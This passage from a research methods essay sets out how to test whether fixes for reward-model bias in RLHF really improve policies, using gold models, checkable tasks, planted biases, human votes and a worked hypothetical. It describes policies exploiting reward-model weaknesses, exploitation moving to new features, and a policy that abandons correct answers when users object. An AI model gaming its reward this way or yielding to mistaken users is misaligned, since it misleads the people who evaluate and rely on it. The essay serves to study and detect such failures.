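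The study of raters misled by RLHF is a precedent for the general approach because it compared raters' judgments with both the training reward and actual correctness. The test works only where correctness is known, so an evaluator whose errors on factual questions are unrelated to the reward model's could still share its biases about advice or creative writing.

### Several gold models in turn

A gain measured by one gold model may be specific to that model. Wen and colleagues set a precedent for using several when they used each of ten reward models in turn as the gold model. But all ten came from the same base model, so errors inherited from it could appear in every one.

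A stronger version, proposed here, would use three gold models from different model families, each trained on the choices of a different group of annotators. Each gold model labels the training data for one proxy. Researchers then optimize two policies against each proxy, one with the fix and one without, and score all six policies with all three gold models. They also optimize one policy directly against each gold model to show how much gain was available, which makes scores on different scales comparable.

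The most informative scores come from the two gold models that did not label the proxy's data. Suppose a fix raises a policy's share of the available gain from 60% to 75% on the gold model that supplied the labels, but only from 40% to 42% on the other two. Most of the improvement is then specific to the labeling model. If all three scores rise by a similar amount, a bias in one gold model can't explain the gain, but a bias shared by all three still could.

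The experiments by Wen and colleagues also suggest how to screen fixes before training any policy. For the same number of test answers or the same annotation budget, a reward model's accuracy predicted the policy's results better when the test set had more answers per prompt. The prompts should also resemble those on which researchers will test the policy. Under PPO, accuracy predicted the results less well as GPT-4o rewrote more of the test prompts.

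### Tasks with checkable answers

Tone and layout don't affect the result when a program checks an answer against a known solution. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used such checks to test whether reward models can recognize correct answers. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The table shows the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the correct answer. Guessing would score 0.50.

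| Reward model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | MATH | MBPP-Plus (code) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

InternLM2 recognized correct math solutions 73% of the time but did worse than guessing on code. A policy optimized against it could therefore improve at math while its programs got worse. Frick and colleagues found early signs of this on MBPP-Plus, where many reward models eventually chose worse programs as the number of candidates grew.

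Results from Wen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Under best-of-$n$ selection, a reward model's accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts correlated only weakly with a policy's math results (0.24 to 0.34), compared with 0.61 for its accuracy on math prompts.

The measured effect of a fix can depend on the format of the test questions as well as their subject. The length penalty that left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged reduced accuracy on open-ended questions, perhaps because picking an answer from a list is easier than writing one. Evaluations of a fix therefore need several checkable tasks, including at least one that resembles the policy's intended use.

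These tests take few resources to run, but a model can reach a correct final answer through nonsensical reasoning, especially in multiple choice. To limit this, Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Checkable tasks also provide no evidence about the advice, explanations and conversation that developers use RLHF for.

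### Controls with known outcomes

Researchers can test an evaluation by running it on policies with known faults. For a fix that lengthens answers, the natural control is a policy rewarded only for length, like the one Singhal and colleagues trained. Judging by its name, NaiveVerbosityModel in the table above may be a related control for reward models.

The control, a policy rewarded only for length, is most useful when its target length is the fixed policy's average. A judge then compares the two policies' answers. If they tie, the comparison gives no evidence that the fixed policy's answers are better than what a reward for length alone can produce.

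A sound judge shouldn't reward length itself, but it may have good reason to prefer answers from a policy trained for length, because that policy may also have learned to add useful detail. Padding the starting policy's answers with repetition is a stricter control because the extra words add no information. If the judge prefers the padded versions, it overrates length. To test for confidence without any training, researchers can instruct the starting policy to sound assertive, as Hosking and colleagues did, and check whether its win rate rises without any gain in accuracy. Each control tests only one feature, so a judge that passes the length control can still overrate confidence.

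Planting a bias tests whether an evaluation can detect a problem known to exist. In a constructed example, a gold model labels the proxy's training data. Researchers confirm that ending an answer with "Would you like to know more?" doesn't change its gold score, then change some labels so that answers with this ending win. The proxy trained on these labels has a bias that the gold model lacks, and a fix aimed at that bias should make the ending rarer without lowering the gold score.

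To test whether an evaluation detects exploitation that moves from one bias to another, researchers can plant two biases in the reward model, each favoring a different phrase. The second phrase should be one that often appears in answers without the first. They then apply the fix only to the first bias. If the second phrase becomes more common and the evaluation doesn't flag the change, it would probably miss subtler cases too.

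Parts of this design have precedents. Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for bold text in a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues simulated annotators who valued two useless features as well as quality, and fitted a reward model to 100,000 of their choices. They then removed one useless feature from the reward and compared the resulting policy with their formulas' predictions. In a case of harmful substitution, quality fell by an average of 0.0935, against a predicted 0.0938. All eight simulated cases were classified correctly in each of 50 repetitions.

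A fix must pass such a test, but passing does not prove that it works on real biases. A real bias may be spread over many small changes in wording, which are harder to count than a planted phrase.

### Human preference after training

Frick and colleagues tested reward models by training policies with them and evaluating the policies using human votes. Each of nine popular reward models scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers labeled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and another, of randomly chosen rank, as rejected. They then trained a policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, so the nine policies differed only in the reward model used.

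The researchers put these policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. The 12,190 votes gave these scores, with 95% intervals of about 10 points in each direction:

| Policy | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Trained with Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Trained with Athene 8B | 1209 |
| Trained with InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| Trained with OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| Trained with ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
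| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before DPO | 1178 |
| Trained with Skywork 8B | 1176 |
| Trained with Skywork 27B | 1173 |
| Trained with InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Trained with Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement over the starting policy. Larger reward models weren't reliably better, since the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 beat the 20-billion-parameter version and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron came last. Among these reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results.

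The best predictor was accuracy on a separate set of human choices from Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.77. With nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, and the highest correlation among many tends to be an overestimate. Two metrics that compared how reward models and voters ranked 20 chat models had almost no correlation with the outcome. Scoring each reward model by its accuracy near the low end of its range across prompt types raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit its reward model wherever that model is weak.

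The test also has a shared bias, because Arena voters supplied both the accuracy labels and the final votes. If voters overrate a style, a reward model that scores that style too highly will do well on accuracy and produce a popular policy. When the researchers controlled the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human-preference metrics fell slightly, while those with correctness metrics did not change. Some of the researchers had also developed the two Athene models, but blind voting protects the result from favoritism by voters.

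Human votes after training rule out the possibility that the new policy scores better only with an automatic evaluator. They don't rule out the possibility that its answers mislead people, and they are expensive to collect. If the scores follow the usual scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the best policy would win only 55% of votes against the starting model. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of votes. The experiment also covers only one starting policy and one training method, DPO on a fixed set of answers, which carries less risk of overoptimization than long reinforcement learning.

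### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A method called prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of human votes required. A judge evaluates a large number of prompts, people evaluate a small random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge's win rate is from theirs. Let $f$ be 1 if the judge prefers the fixed policy's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the same for a person. The judge evaluates $N$ prompts alone, and both evaluate another $n$. The estimated human win rate is

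$$\hat w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's win rate, and the second corrects its average error. The variance is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}$$

Suppose the judge prefers the fixed policy on 62% of 5,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, the judge prefers it 61% of the time and people prefer it 54% of the time. Subtracting that 7-point gap from 62% gives an estimated human win rate of 55%. The judge's 62% has a standard error of only 0.7 points, so it looks precise even though it is 7 points too high by this estimate.

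How much the method saves depends on how often the judge and people agree. A simple improvement multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat w_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \lambda f_i), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)\,(1+n/N)}$$

When the judge predicts human choices poorly, $\lambda$ is small and the estimate relies mostly on the human votes. The table gives the example's standard errors in percentage points.

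| Judge and people disagree on | 400 human votes alone | Corrected judge | Corrected judge with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of prompts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 25% of prompts | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

If the judge and human voters disagree on a quarter of prompts, the unweighted method is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. The weighted method is about as precise as 520 human votes, a useful but modest gain. At 10% disagreement, the weighted method is as precise as about 1,000 votes.

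The method corrects for the judge's average bias relative to people, whatever feature causes it, so researchers don't have to work out whether the source is length, confidence or something else. But the human-labeled sample must be drawn at random from the same comparison. Researchers can't reuse a correction from an older policy, because a fix may change the features that the judge overrates. The estimate also still includes people's errors, so experts should supply $y$ if the question is whether answers are correct.

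### A hypothetical fix

A hypothetical fix subtracts reward for bold text and lists. Its developers train policies with the penalty at full and half strength, adjust $\beta$ for the change in reward scale, and compare each policy with the best one trained without the penalty. Every figure below is an average over four training runs that gave similar results.

| Measurement | Unfixed | Full strength | Half strength |
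|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with bold or lists | 62% | 15% | 34% |
| Mean tokens | 240 | 236 | 239 |
| Stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 20% | 31% | 21% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Accuracy on 2,000 open-ended factual questions | 56% | 51% | 56% |
| Accuracy on math problems | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Win rate, first judge | – | 58% | 56% |
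| Win rate, judge from another family | – | 52% | 55% |
| Win rate, people (weighted correction) | – | 50% | 55% |

At full strength, the policy is more confident, gives in to mistaken users more often and answers fewer factual questions correctly. If the developers had reported only formatting, math accuracy and the first judge's verdict, they would have recommended full strength. As a control, they instruct the starting policy to sound assertive. Its assertive answers win 57% of comparisons with its ordinary answers under the first judge, but 51% under the second. The first judge probably overrated the confident tone, which helps explain its verdict.

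The half-strength version looks better. No feature outside the target changes by more than the noise, and the two judges and the human sample roughly agree. But the human win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the developers chose this version after seeing its results. So they collect 800 new human votes and again use the judge to make the estimate more precise. The new estimate of the win rate is 54%, with a standard error of 1.6 points.

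When the starting policy comes from another model family, the half-strength fix gives a human win rate of 51% and changes nothing except formatting. The developers can claim that the fix slightly improved one policy's answers, as judged by people, with no detected substitution among the features they measured, but not that it will help other policies or that it is safe at full strength.

### Conclusions that different results permit

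Few teams can run every test. A pool of 64 answers per prompt is enough for feature counts, partial strengths and a first comparison at several levels of optimization pressure, and a few hundred human votes can then correct the judge. Reinforcement learning with several seeds and a second starting policy takes far more compute, but claims about heavily optimized policies require it. The table lists the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results supports.

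| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit accuracy rises, but nobody has optimized a policy | The reward model ranks these test pairs better | Every effect on a policy |
| The fixed policy beats an overtrained baseline but ties with the best unfixed policy | The fix limits the damage from long training | Whether it can raise the best attainable quality |
| The judge's win rate rises, but a length-only policy does equally well | The judge has found no benefit beyond that of a length reward | Whether readers value the added text |
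| Only the gold model that labeled the proxy's data reports a gain | The policy satisfies that model's preferences better | Whether people would agree |
| One judge reports a gain, people report none, and an off-target feature rises | Exploitation has probably moved to a feature that the judge overrates | Whether a weaker fix would avoid this |
| People prefer the fixed policy, but its factual accuracy falls | Answers are more appealing and less accurate | Whether the policy suits uses that don't depend on facts |
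| Quality falls at full strength and rises at partial strength | The full fix subtracts too much | Whether the same strength suits other policies |
| Quality falls at every strength, with no off-target change | The targeted feature probably carried useful information | Whether an unmeasured feature changed |
| Quality and all measured features stay the same, and the policies barely diverge | The fix had almost no effect at this level of pressure | Its effect under stronger optimization |
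| People, independent evaluators and several checkable tasks show a gain with two starting policies, and no off-target feature changes | Answers improved, with no substitution among the measured features | Unmeasured features, other tasks and other policies |
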